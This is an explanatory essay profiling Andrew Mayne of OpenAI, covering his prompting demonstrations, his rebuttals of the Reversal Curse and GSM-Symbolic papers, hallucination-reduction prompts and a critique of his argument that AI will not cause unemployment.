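# Andrew Mayne on explaining OpenAI's models to the public and the OpenAI Podcast

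## How Mayne came to OpenAI and how he demonstrated its models

Andrew Mayne is a magician and thriller writer who joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2020. He has hosted its official podcast since June 2025. OpenAI builds language models, which are trained on text to predict what comes next and can then write, answer questions and follow instructions. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Mayne's job was to find out what the models could do and, later, to explain it to people outside the field. He explained mostly through demonstrations, in which he picked a task, worded the request carefully, and let the audience watch.

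### From stage magic to OpenAI

Mayne had a career in entertainment before he came to OpenAI. By his own account in *About Andrew Mayne*, he worked behind the scenes for David Copperfield, Penn & Teller and David Blaine, starred in the A&E series *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne*, and swam with great white sharks for the Discovery Channel. His novel *The Naturalist* spent six weeks at number one on Amazon's chart. He also created a school programme that used magic to teach critical thinking.

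When OpenAI announced its model GPT-2 in February 2019, Mayne replied on Twitter asking for advice for "a soon-to-be out-of-work novelist". He then read every sample the company published, as he recalls in *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*. One was a news story about unicorns in the Andes that stayed coherent for several hundred words but then described the unicorns as having two horns. The mistake interested him as much as the coherence. Someone at OpenAI noticed how much he talked about GPT-2, and the company invited him to test its successor, GPT-3, before release.

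Mayne planned to launch AI Channels, an app built on GPT-3 that, among other things, broke down news stories and explained difficult subjects. OpenAI featured the app in June 2020 when it opened GPT-3 to developers through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). But Mayne writes in *Why I Didn't Launch AI Channels* that GPT-3 was too expensive and too slow for a consumer app, so he dropped the project and joined OpenAI that summer as an engineer on the API team. His official title was "Member of Technical Staff". He describes himself as OpenAI's "first prompt engineer", while a 2026 speaker biography from the FreedomFest conference calls him "one of the company's first". Prompt engineering is the craft of wording prompts, the text a user gives a model to get a response.

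Some biographies say Mayne moved into communications in 2021. He says OpenAI asked him to become its science communicator after about two years on the API team, which points to mid-2022. He certainly had the job by mid-2022, because The Creative Penn, a podcast for authors, was already introducing him that way during the argument that broke out that June over whether Google's LaMDA model was sentient. He kept his engineering work when he took on the new role, so there may never have been an exact date for the move.

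Mayne left OpenAI after four years. He founded Interdimensional, a consultancy that helps companies use AI, and is a partner in Zero Shot Fund, an investment fund. So he still has a commercial interest in people finding these models useful, as he did at OpenAI.

### Getting GPT-3 to continue a pattern

The version of GPT-3 that Mayne first worked with was a base model, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given a question, it might answer or it might add more questions. Prompting it well meant writing an opening whose most natural continuation was what the user wanted.

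Mayne had a routine for showing this to reporters, politicians, developers and board members. He published it years later as *GPT Demo Set List*, where he remarks that he had accidentally rebuilt his old stage act, with set tricks in a set order. He opened with the first words of the Gettysburg Address written as a row of numbers beginning 15137, 4776, 290. Software cuts text into tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of one, and gives the model an ID number for each token instead of the letters. The model's whole task is to predict the next number. Then he typed "A long time ago" and let the model finish. He could change the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each choice. At a low temperature the model tended to produce something like the opening of *Star Wars* every time, while at a higher one the continuations varied widely.

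An essay further down the list compared *Stranger Things* with Stephen King's *It* and was meant for people who assumed GPT-3 was just a database that was easier to search. In a more business-oriented example, the model used a customer's messy complaint about a video game called World War Mice to answer five numbered questions.

The sentence-to-email prompt is the clearest case of the underlying trick. It went into OpenAI's documentation at GPT-3's launch. Mayne thinks he invented it, though in *Early Sentence-to-Email Prompts* he offers to step aside for anyone with an earlier claim. It works like this:

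1. Write a one-line instruction, such as "Thank John for the book. Andrew".
2. Under it, write the email that would carry it out, with a subject line, a greeting, a few polite sentences and a signature.
3. Do the same for several other cases. Mayne used praise for a burger restaurant, a $500 invoice, a party invitation and a query about how some plans were coming along, with three hash marks as a separator.
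4. Add a new one-line instruction and stop.

The model produces an email without an explicit request for one because the prompt alternates one-line instructions with emails and ends with an instruction. The most likely continuation is therefore an email from the right sender to the right recipient. This technique, called few-shot prompting, gives the model a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case. Unlike fine-tuning, which changes a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, few-shot prompting leaves the model unchanged, so the effect disappears without the examples.

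Mayne advises keeping the examples consistent, but in his own prompt one subject line reads "Part Friday night!" and the first pair lacks its hash marks. The prompt seems to have worked anyway, so the model can't have needed a very tidy pattern.

The examples also add details that the instructions don't contain, a pattern Mayne doesn't remark on. Kathy Powell's instruction mentions only the burger restaurant's great service, but her email adds that the staff is outstanding and that she enjoys every visit. Jenny's party gains singing, drinking and dancing. A model that continues this pattern will fill each message with plausible details that nobody supplied. This hardly matters in a thank-you note, but elsewhere the same behaviour produces hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In 2020 it could be seen as a strength. The Dynamically Typed newsletter piece *One month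 in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* singled out another Mayne experiment, which turned film scripts into prose, as particularly impressive, partly because the story contained relevant details that were not in the script.

(Mayne's own complaint about the email prompt is different. People now use a model to turn a sentence into an email, and the recipient uses a model to turn it back into a sentence.)

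### Doing without examples

Mayne soon argued that many tasks didn't need examples, which take up room in the prompt. In a post called *The GPT-3 Zero Shot approach*, he pointed out that a number of the prompts in OpenAI's documentation contained none. This is called zero-shot prompting, and one of his favourite prompts shows how it could work even on a base model. It begins "My second grader asked me what this passage means", followed by the passage, which in one version is about 600 words of Wikipedia on quantum computing. The prompt ends with "I rephrased it for him, in plain language a second grader can understand" and an opening quotation mark. It doesn't tell the model to summarise, but only a simple summary would complete the anecdote. With "eighth grader" in place of "second grader", the summary comes out more advanced.

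In *OpenAI API Alchemy*, a blog post from his GPT-3 period, Mayne described this as "honest to goodness getting what the text is saying". The outputs he printed show that the model could adjust its style to a reader, but they are weak evidence that it had understood the article. In the second-grade version, a hundred people fail to solve a problem in a hundred years with a regular computer, then solve it with a quantum one. The story is simple, but a child would learn almost nothing from it about quantum computers. The eighth-grade version ends with the unqualified claim that quantum computing is faster than classical computing, which is true only for certain kinds of problem.

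The argument for zero-shot prompting has held up better than the example. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) used GPT-3 as a case study and found that zero-shot prompts can significantly outperform few-shot ones. They argued that the examples in a prompt mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it a new one. If so, a sentence about a second grader can help the model locate the task just as well, with less text.

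Mayne also tested how much text GPT-3 could use at once. He reported that in a single request it could recall details from a 1,500-word article, repeat passages of it verbatim, and reproduce more than 250 items from a list. The model's context window, the most text it could handle at once, was about 2,000 tokens. English text usually has more tokens than words, so his article nearly filled the window. This was "memory" only in a narrow sense, since nothing carries over to the next request unless the user sends it again. Mayne had other tests for the point at which long prompts lost coherence, but says he never formalised them into a test bench.

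### Wordle, and letters the model could not see

Tokens caused the best-known failure Mayne set out to fix, GPT-4's poor play at Wordle. In Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right and which are in the wrong place. The game was one of the first things people tried when OpenAI began testing GPT-4 internally in the summer of 2022. The model often lost track of letter positions and failed to use the feedback.

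For example, in The Conversation's *ChatGPT struggles with Wordle puzzles*, the author asked GPT-4 for words with E in second place and L in fourth (the answer was "mealy") and got "beryl", "feral", "heral", "merle", "revel" and "pearl". Only "merle" fits. The other five have E in the right place but L in fifth, an error one would expect if the model never received the words letter by letter. *The “spelling miracle”*, an independent study of GPT-3's spelling, calls that model "character blind", since it received a word such as "mayonnaise" as three numbers (743, 6415 and 786). On this view, it is surprising that such a model can spell at all.

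Mayne's remedy, described in *Bracketing Letters for Wordle*, was to put each letter in its own brackets, so that MAGIC becomes `[M][A][G][I][C]`. This stops the letters from merging into larger chunks. Mayne adds that models are trained on a lot of computer code, in which brackets separate items. His prompt explains the rules, gives a blank row of five bracketed dashes, and shows a sample guess, `[A][P][P][L][E]`. If the secret word is MAGIC, the reply goes letter by letter: A is in the incorrect position, P is not in the word, and so on. Both the guesses and the feedback keep each letter in its own position, so the model can work with them.

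He reports that GPT-4 could then follow the rules and propose good guesses, though it "wasn't automatically 'great'" from that prompt alone. He doesn't say how many games it played or won. In *ChatGPT-4 plays Wordle*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum also got the game working with marked letters and blamed the earlier failures on poor prompting.

Some people called the brackets cheating. Mayne answers that they add no knowledge and don't give away the word, but only "fix the interface". He is right for someone building an app, since a few lines of code can add the brackets without the user ever seeing them. His answer is less persuasive as a claim about what GPT-4 could do by itself, because the model was bad at breaking a word into its letters, and in Mayne's version a person has already done that. An ordinary player in 2023 who typed in a guess and got nonsense back had no way of knowing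 that punctuation would help. The weakness didn't disappear quickly, either. In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5, the programmer Max Woolf was still writing about whether modern models could count the b's in "blueberry". He called it an adversarial question, "but it's not unfair".

### How far a good demonstration goes

A working demonstration shows that the model can do a task at least once with a given prompt, but not how often it will succeed. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.2, a demonstrator who tries ten times and keeps the best result has about a 0.89 chance of having a success to show, even though the model fails four times in five.

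There is no sign that Mayne chose his outputs this way, and he ran his GPT-3 routine in front of people. But he did choose the prompts. GPT-3 at low temperature gave much the same answer each time, so a prompt that had worked in rehearsal was likely to work in the meeting. Its success there was little evidence of how well GPT-3 would respond to whatever the visitor typed the next day.

The same reasoning also applies to criticism of the model, and Mayne has emphasized this more. As Wordle showed, one failed prompt doesn't establish that a model lacks an ability, and most of his later disputes with research papers start from this point. But an engineer deciding whether to rely on a model needs results from many cases, preferably chosen by someone else, with the wording fixed in advance and the failures counted. Mayne gives similar advice in a post in his prompting guide, where he tells readers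 to build a varied set of tests from their own real tasks and not to go by benchmarks alone.

That guide, which he put online in 2026, collects more than sixty posts on his years of prompting. In the introduction, Mayne warns that some of the techniques are "a bit outdated" and date from models that nobody uses any more. He doesn't say which, but a few are easy to identify. He calls it misguided to rely for accuracy on `best_of`, a GPT-3 setting that generated several answers and returned the one the model rated most probable. He thinks adjusting the temperature is often unnecessary with current models. The largest change is in the purpose of a prompt. *The Evolution of Prompts* describes a shift from patterns for the model to complete towards plain descriptions of the finished product and how to judge it. That suits reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer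 and can check a draft against the description. He still recommends separating the instruction from the material it applies to, and repeating the instruction in a long prompt. He also notes that a model small enough to run on a laptop can now do every item on the old set list.

### Pictures, a refrigerator and Sora

As science communicator, Mayne had to explain image models. He worked on OpenAI's video about DALL·E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and collaborated with producers behind the YouTube channel PBS Space Time. He remembers the video as fun mainly because text-to-image models are so hard to explain.

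GPT-4, released in March 2023, was harder to promote, for different reasons. In a later memoir, *Inside the Launch of GPT-4*, Mayne describes his role by then as part engineer and part communicator. The researchers had benchmark scores, but he had seen reporters lose interest in them. He saw two advances worth explaining: the context window had grown from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 32,000, and the model could take in images as well as text. He wanted a single example of image input that needed no setup. Late one night, just before the launch, he opened the refrigerator and remembered an old demonstration of IBM's Watson that suggested recipes from a typed list of ingredients. He photographed the shelves and asked GPT-4 what he could make. It gave him several suggestions. His bosses loved it, and the photo appeared in the launch examples and then in the news.

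*GPT-4 Vision Refrigerator Demo* is also unusually open about what Mayne left out. He knew that the model was worse at mazes and at finding Waldo in a crowd, because those tasks require a systematic search of the picture and the model mostly took in the gist. Suggesting dinners from a photo of a refrigerator requires only the gist. If the model misses the mustard or misidentifies a jar, its suggestions still look sensible, and the audience can't check them against the shelves. The demo therefore fairly showed what the new feature was good for, but gave little indication of how accurately it read images.

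Mayne had left OpenAI's staff and was hosting its podcast by the time he made his best-known claim about video. OpenAI launched Sora, an invite-only app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, at the end of September 2025. Seventy-two hours later, Mayne published a post titled *Sora: The ChatGPT Moment for Generative Video*, in which he noted that the app had already reached the top of Apple's App Store and that he was spending hours in it. OpenAI employees had already used the phrase "ChatGPT moment" in a briefing for reporters before the launch, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Launches Sora, a Social Feed App for AI-Generated Short Videos* (2025), but they were describing what Sora might become. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, preferred "GPT-3.5 moment for video", which compares Sora to a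 model without implying that it would attract a large audience.

The bigger comparison seemed sound for about a week. MacRumors reported in *OpenAI's Sora AI Video App Hits 1 Million Downloads* (2025) that Peebles had announced Sora passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, while still limited to invited users in the United States and Canada. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubted that the app would last, citing the cost of producing the videos as a major reason.

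OpenAI shut the Sora app seven months after launch. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts the app's reported spending on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, at $15 million a day and its lifetime in-app revenue at $1.4 million. On those figures, the revenue would have paid for a little over two hours of running the app. The cost figure is second-hand, but it could be far too high and the app would still have cost much more than it earned. These losses don't mean the videos were bad, and Activant calls the field technically impressive. But Mayne had three days of downloads and his own enthusiasm to go on, and he couldn't judge from those whether OpenAI could afford to keep the app running.

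## His replies to papers on what language models cannot do

Mayne blamed GPT-4's trouble with Wordle on how people had posed the task, and he has said much the same about several research papers. He makes the general argument in *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication*, a post in his prompting guide. Because papers come out slowly and models change quickly, he argues, a headline about something AI can't do is often based on a model two or three years old. He also thinks that many academics spend too little time using the models and don't try hard enough to disprove their own conclusions. Some critical papers, in his view, come from people with decades in the field who want to show that everyone else is making a fundamental mistake. When he looks into claims of a fundamental limit, he writes, "a surprising number of them fall apart on inspection". He recommends treating such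 a claim as a hypothesis and rerunning the experiment with the data arranged differently.

Mayne accepts that models have limits. He says they may hit unexpected roadblocks, and he doubts that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is the most efficient design possible. He compares it with the human genome, which he puts at about 1.6 gigabytes. He answered a paper on visual reasoning with a prompt that improved GPT-4's results, but he still called the researchers "directionally correct".

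Mayne's complaint about old models doesn't apply to two of the papers he replied to, since both included some of the strongest models available at the time. In both replies, he disputes the design of the test.

### The Reversal Curse

In September 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues, in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, described a failure they named the Reversal Curse. They invented facts about people who don't exist, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on them. A model trained with the name first could go from the name to the description, but it couldn't say who composed Abyssal Melodies. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Models trained with the description first likewise couldn't go from the name to the description.

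"The Reversal Curse" reports that the failure persisted across different training settings, model sizes and model families. It also persisted when each fact was reworded several ways, when facts were rewritten as questions and answers, and when the training data included other facts in both orders. But a model that has "A is B" in its prompt can work out "B is A", so the failure concerns what a model learns from training and has little to do with whether it can follow the logic.

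A second test used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The best-known example was Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in GPT-4's training data, or in which order. "The Reversal Curse" offers the curse only as a hypothesis to explain the gap. The argument rests mainly on the experiments with invented facts, because the experimenters controlled what the model had seen.

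Mayne replied that November in *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* and released his training data. He objected to the format of the original training data. *The Reversal Curse* had split each fact in two, with the first part as the "prompt" and the rest as the "completion". Some fine-tuning setups count only the errors a model makes in the completion. If A is the name and B the description, training on the completion alone raises p(B | A), the probability of the description given the name, but gives the model no practice at producing the name. Mayne left the prompt empty and put the whole sentence in the completion, which trains the model on p(A) × p(B | A). He also made a version in the message format that ChatGPT-style models use.

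In his later retelling, Mayne reports, without giving figures, that a model trained the paper's way failed on the reversed question, while the same model trained his way could answer in both directions. He concludes that the supposed roadblock came, at least in large part, from how the paper's examples were built.

Mayne's reply has several problems as a refutation. Daniel Paleka, a researcher, raised the point about the split format in a comment on Berglund and colleagues' summary of their paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. A co-author answered that they had trained on both the prompt and the completion, and had said so in the appendix. If so, the model had already practiced producing the names, and the difference Mayne relied on mostly disappears. Paleka withdrew his comment and said he no longer saw why Mayne's post put so much weight on the format.

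The choice of name matters even more. By Paleka's reading of the post, the new format worked for a made-up fact about Tom Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne. The replying author pointed out that training on a single name may just make the model more likely to say "Tom Cruise" whatever the question. Asking the tuned model about other invented books would test this. If it credits those to Tom Cruise too, it hasn't learned who wrote the first one. Training on many authors and many books would make it easier to detect a model that just repeats one name.

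Mayne's retelling describes something closer to that better experiment, with "fake books and fake authors", although the 2023 data concerned a book falsely attributed to Tom Cruise. He may have run both experiments. Success with many invented authors would be a real counterexample, and the results would be worth publishing in a table. The retelling is also imprecise about the paper. Mayne describes the training examples as a chat between a user and an assistant, and argues that chat models learn to be cautious about what users tell them, but the paper used GPT-3 and Llama-1, which were not chat models. He also finds it surprising that the researchers "didn't try basic variations", but the paper lists four kinds.

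Mayne reads the model's success with facts in the prompt as a sign that the training setup was at fault. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, found the result interesting mainly because a model can reason like a person from facts in its prompt and still fail to do so from facts it absorbed in training. Evans has the stronger argument here, and I think most readers of the experiment would agree, because showing that a model can use a fact in its prompt doesn't show that it stored the fact in a usable form.

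Other critics accepted the result but disputed its importance. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) treats it as a feature of how networks look up knowledge, with no bearing on their ability to reason. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, gave a similar explanation on LessWrong, in which the network stores something like a table where the entry from A to B is separate from any entry from B to A. People have a mild version of the same problem, since few can recite the alphabet backwards as easily as forwards.

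The writer Gwern Branwen suggested a fix, which was to also train models on reversed text, and later listed several papers in which this greatly reduced the problem. Nanda expected it to work but thought it sidestepped the interesting question of why a model that learns one direction doesn't also learn the other.

Researchers still treat the curse as real. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* analyses it mathematically in two simplified models, one of them a one-layer transformer. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2026) traces it to the way transformers represent concepts, which it says may be inconsistent and entangled, so that the model fails to connect its knowledge to one stable idea of a person or thing. Asking a current chatbot about Mary Lee Pfeiffer won't settle the matter. As Zero To Mastery's *Exercise* hints to its students,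 newer models have training data from after the study came out, and the study publicized the missing link from her name to her son's. Rerunning old tests on new models, as Mayne advises, therefore requires new questions.

### GSM-Symbolic and the warning prompt

Mayne's second case concerns school mathematics. GSM8K is a widely used set of primary-school word problems, and its questions may have been in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned some of these problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. They tested 25 models. In another test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five, although they still count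 towards the total. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell by as much as 65%.

The researchers worked at Apple, and the paper got a great deal of attention. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, recommended it to everyone working with AI. He quoted the senior author, Mehrdad Farajtabar, who had found "no evidence of formal reasoning" and attributed the models' behaviour to fragile pattern matching.

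Mayne answered with a post arguing that a simple prompt can dramatically improve results on the benchmark. He objected in passing that the paper grouped tiny models, one with only 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), with much larger ones. His fix was to add a line at the top of the prompt warning the model that the question might contain something odd. A video commentary transcribed as Learning Library's *Flaws in Apple's AI Reasoning Benchmark* credits the idea to "Andrew M" and reports that performance "improved by 90%".

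That figure is second-hand and ambiguous. If a model gets 40% of the altered problems right, a 90% improvement in its score takes it to 76%, while removing 90% of its errors takes it to 94%. Without the starting score and the number of problems, readers can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the warning restored.

The commentator's argument for the warning is reasonable. Developers train models to be helpful and to take questions as sincere, so GSM-NoOp measures gullibility along with reasoning. If a one-sentence warning is enough to make a model discard the extra clause, the model must already have been able to solve the problem. This counts against the strong claim that models do not reason at all.

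The warning is much less useful to anyone who wants to rely on the model, because it tells the model what kind of mistake to look for, and people with a real problem seldom know which of their details are irrelevant. An app could add the warning to every question, but someone would then have to check that the model doesn't start discarding details that matter. A fair test would add the same warning to the original problems and count any new errors. The idea also wasn't new. In 2023, researchers tried telling models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, but all the prompting methods in their study remained sensitive to distractions. Of the problems a model could solve with a basic prompt, it consistently solved no more than 18% across every type of distraction.

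Later work has criticised the paper more harshly than Mayne did, and for different reasons. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses it as a case study in weak statistics. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in a set of 100, its score will vary from set to set with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. Scores of 75% on one set and 85% on another would be unremarkable, even if the new names and numbers made no difference to the model. So a swing of about ten points, which Farajtabar had presented as a sign of fragility, may be partly chance, though chance can't explain a fall of 65%. A 2026 paper on GSM8K adds that models are highly sensitive to the formatting of a prompt, which makes such results harder to interpret and generalise.

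The large drops in accuracy came from the irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the most telling check on this finding, reran the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It reproduced the original result with all the problems included, but the effect shrank drastically after it excluded problems in which the added clause might reasonably affect the answer. This suggests that the models were often making a sensible guess that the information was there for a reason, like a pupil who has learned that every number in a word problem gets used.

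This supports Mayne's suspicion of the test, though it points to a fault in the questions, whereas he had blamed the prompt. It also slightly weakens the case for his remedy, because if a clause really is ambiguous, warning the model that it may be a trick tells it which reading the examiner wants. The rerun also has a weakness, since its result depends on someone's judgement of which clauses are ambiguous.

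Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure of this kind. Another group of researchers varied a short common-sense puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters without changing its structure or difficulty. The scores of most leading models still swung widely, including those of the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. Those models are now old, so Mayne would be right to ask for a rerun with newer ones.

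### Hallucination and "I don't know"

Mayne approaches hallucination in the same way, by asking what about the task caused the error. His favourite example, in *Prompts to Reduce Hallucinations*, is the question "What year did Tom Hanks go to the moon?" Early models often answered with a year. Mayne's explanation is that the models strongly associated Hanks with the moon because he starred in *Apollo 13*, and that they hadn't learned they could decline to answer.

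He therefore wrote a prompt that showed it the option. The model has to label statements as true, false or unknown, and the examples include one of each:

- "Tom Hanks is an actor" is true.
- "The Moon is made of cheese" is false.
- "Zigabur Karbinski won the Pulitzer Prize in 1989" is unknown, because Mayne made Karbinski up.

The prompt ends with a rule against guessing. Mayne reports that, given this pattern, the model was more likely to answer "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise have made up answers to. He calls the prompt imperfect but better than using no special prompt, and gives no counts. With a second template, the model is supposed to give an answer, a confidence level and a citation, and to reply "I don't know" when its confidence is low and it has no source. He also suggests fine-tuning on thousands of such examples, which he says can make a model quite good at recognising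 what it doesn't know.

The Karbinski example and the Hanks question test different skills. Nobody has heard of Karbinski, so a model can get that one right by recognizing that the name is unfamiliar. Everything in the Hanks question is familiar, and the right response is that he never went, so a model that has learned to flag unfamiliar names could still get it wrong. One weakness of the second template is that a model that invents a fact can also invent a citation for it. Any prompt of this sort can also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly, so a proper test has to count the right answers lost as well as the wrong ones avoided.

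OpenAI researchers later gave a reason for the guessing that fits Mayne's account. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes it to benchmarks that penalise uncertain answers. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" however small *p* is. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores better only when *p* is above one half. The paper proposes changing how the main benchmarks are scored, which would have a much broader effect than a line in a prompt.

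In a video on hallucinations, Mayne compares them to human error, since people also say false things when they have bad information or reason badly from good information. The comparison holds for the causes he names. The benchmarks reward guessing much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers does, and someone who half-remembers *Apollo 13* might place Hanks on the wrong mission. The comparison is also useful for people who think hallucinations are random noise, because the false answer usually has some connection to the question.

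Comparing models to people works less well as a guide to when a model will be wrong. In one of the OpenAI paper's examples, a model was asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. A person might misremember a friend's birthday, but would rarely guess a stranger's after that instruction. The Reversal Curse is another case, since someone who had just named Tom Cruise's mother would hardly struggle to name her son. *Strange Errors and Familiar Flaws*, from the United Nations University, calls for ways to predict both human-like AI mistakes and those peculiar to machines. People decide how far to trust someone partly by whether they hesitate and what else they seem to know, but a model's fluent answer gives little evidence of either.

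## His case that AI will not end human work, and his views on risk and regulation

When Mayne replies to research papers, he usually argues that models can do more than their critics think. On employment he goes much further, supposing that machines will one day beat people at just about everything, but he still expects there to be work for anyone who wants it. He made this case in *In the AI Economy, There Will Be Zero Percent Unemployment* (2024), an essay he wrote for the libertarian magazine *Reason* when he was already running his AI consultancy.

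### The argument and its evidence

Mayne argues that companies automate to cut costs, competition pushes them to lower their prices, and the profits they keep go into new products and businesses, so the economy grows. Growth raises the demand for labour. In his view, AI and robots meet part of that demand but never all of it, because the economy's needs grow faster than anyone can build machines. Employers therefore hire people even for work a machine would do better, since the machines are being used for something more valuable.

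A lot of historical evidence supports the early steps of Mayne's argument. He points out that 80% of Americans worked on farms two centuries ago and barely 1% do now, and a farmer then could hardly have guessed what work everyone else would do.

Some of his numbers are less reliable. He writes that US GDP went from $11 trillion to $27 trillion in 20 years, but those figures aren't adjusted for inflation. With that adjustment, the economy grew by roughly half. He also says the US economy grew 108.2% and Europe's 45.61%. A rise from $11 trillion to $27 trillion is 145%, so his two US figures can't measure the same thing over the same period. When he compares Apple's 161,000 employees with McDonald's 150,000, he leaves out the roughly two million people who work for McDonald's franchisees.

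History is less useful for judging the claim that growth raises demand for labour. Mayne imagines the tax-preparation firm H&R Block replacing 90% of its seasonal staff with AI. Its profits rise sharply, the money flows elsewhere in the economy, and the accountants end up with better opportunities. But the money creates jobs for people only if the work it pays for still needs people. Displaced farmworkers could move into factory work or teaching because farm machinery couldn't do those jobs, but the machines Mayne imagines could do the new jobs too.

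So nearly everything depends on machines staying scarce. Mayne supports this partly by citing the Second World War. US unemployment fell to 0.8% in October 1944, as factories took on millions of women who had not had such opportunities before. He grants that the war was an outlier, but he expects AI to create at least as much demand. By 1944, though, the armed forces had taken more than 11 million people out of the civilian workforce, and the government was buying almost anything the factories could make. The episode is good evidence that employers will train nearly anyone when they are desperate for workers, but not that they will be desperate when they could install a machine instead. It also fits Mayne's view that people learn new work best on the job, not in a government programme after the town factory has closed.

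He also cites the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI expected a minor release, soon had more than 100 million users, and had to divert supercomputers meant for training new models. Mayne was there, and the shortage was real. But ChatGPT was free, so it isn't surprising that people wanted more of it than OpenAI could supply. The effect on wages depends on how much compute people want at a price that covers its cost, and on whether supply catches up.

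The title's claim of zero unemployment is wrong even if Mayne is right about demand. He expects people to change jobs more often, and most people who change jobs spend some time out of work. If everyone worked for 24 months and then took one month to find the next job, unemployment would be 1/25, or 4%, even if there were a vacancy for every unemployed person.

### What comparative advantage secures

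The last step comes from David Ricardo, the economist who explained two centuries ago why a country can gain by importing things it could make more cheaply itself. Mayne reverses the example by making England the cheaper producer of wine, whereas Ricardo gave Portugal the advantage in both wine and cloth. The logic still holds. Portugal does best to put its workers into wine, where its advantage is larger, and buy its cloth from England.

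For machines and people, suppose that an hour of work produces the following value:

| | Design | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| One machine-hour | $100 | $10 |
| One human hour | $1 | $5 |

The machine is better than the person at both design and bookkeeping. While machines are scarce, every machine-hour can go to design, so using one for bookkeeping means giving up $100 to gain $10. The firm is better off paying a person up to $5 an hour to keep the books. Bookkeeping is the person's comparative advantage, even though the machine is twice as good at it.

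Now suppose firms build so many machines that they run out of $100 design work, and the price of a machine-hour drops to $2. A machine can do a person's hour of bookkeeping in half an hour, for $1, so no firm will pay the person more than $1 an hour. In general, if a machine-hour costs *r* dollars, the most the person can earn an hour is $5 or *r*/2, whichever is smaller. The wage starts to fall once *r* drops below $10.

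At $1 an hour, the person still has a job and a comparative advantage in bookkeeping. Mayne's argument therefore implies that people will have jobs, but it implies good wages only while machines stay scarce. Yet he predicts "meaningful, well-compensated careers" for virtually anyone who wants to work.

### Whether machines stay scarce

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, makes a similar argument more cautiously in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He says only that good jobs are possible, and that they could depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Compute is such a limit, but energy isn't because people need it too. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, people might not be able to afford fuel or food. Smith gives the example of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things but lost that work once the land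 and human care they needed were worth more in other uses.

Smith also worries more than Mayne about how people will move between jobs. Mayne thinks that, by and large, even a 59-year-old will find meaningful work without trouble. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years and then shifting to something more valuable, by which time the medical schools would have declined.

Readers often tell Smith that compute will get cheap. He answers that a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for AI, so taking a machine off its best job will always be expensive. In the example, this requires new $100 work to appear as fast as new machines do. But *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, an Effective Altruism Forum post built around a calculator for such scenarios, concludes that compute limits the replacement of people only to the extent that many extremely valuable tasks each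 take an enormous amount of it. Mayne assumes such tasks will exist but doesn't say what they are.

The most careful treatment is by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes AGI that can do any valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and a supply of compute that grows without limit. Restrepo distinguishes work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, from work that needn't, such as hospitality or the arts. In his model, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of essential work. Some of the other work may still be done only by people, but their pay for it can't exceed what it would cost to automate.

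In Restrepo's model, the wage for work that machines also do settles at the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute needed to replace the worker. Replacing an hour of work by the bookkeeper above takes half a machine-hour, so if the price of a machine-hour settles at $2, the bookkeeper's hourly wage stays at $1 however large the economy becomes. With one machine-hour for every human hour, people would earn a third of all income (0.5/1.5), but with 100 they would earn about half of one per cent (0.5/100.5) at the same wage.

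This partly supports Mayne's case. Restrepo finds that people can still work for positive wages, and that on average they earn more than they did before AGI. But their pay stops rising with the economy, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, distinguished between surviving automation and sharing in the growth it brings, which Mayne conflates in his essay.

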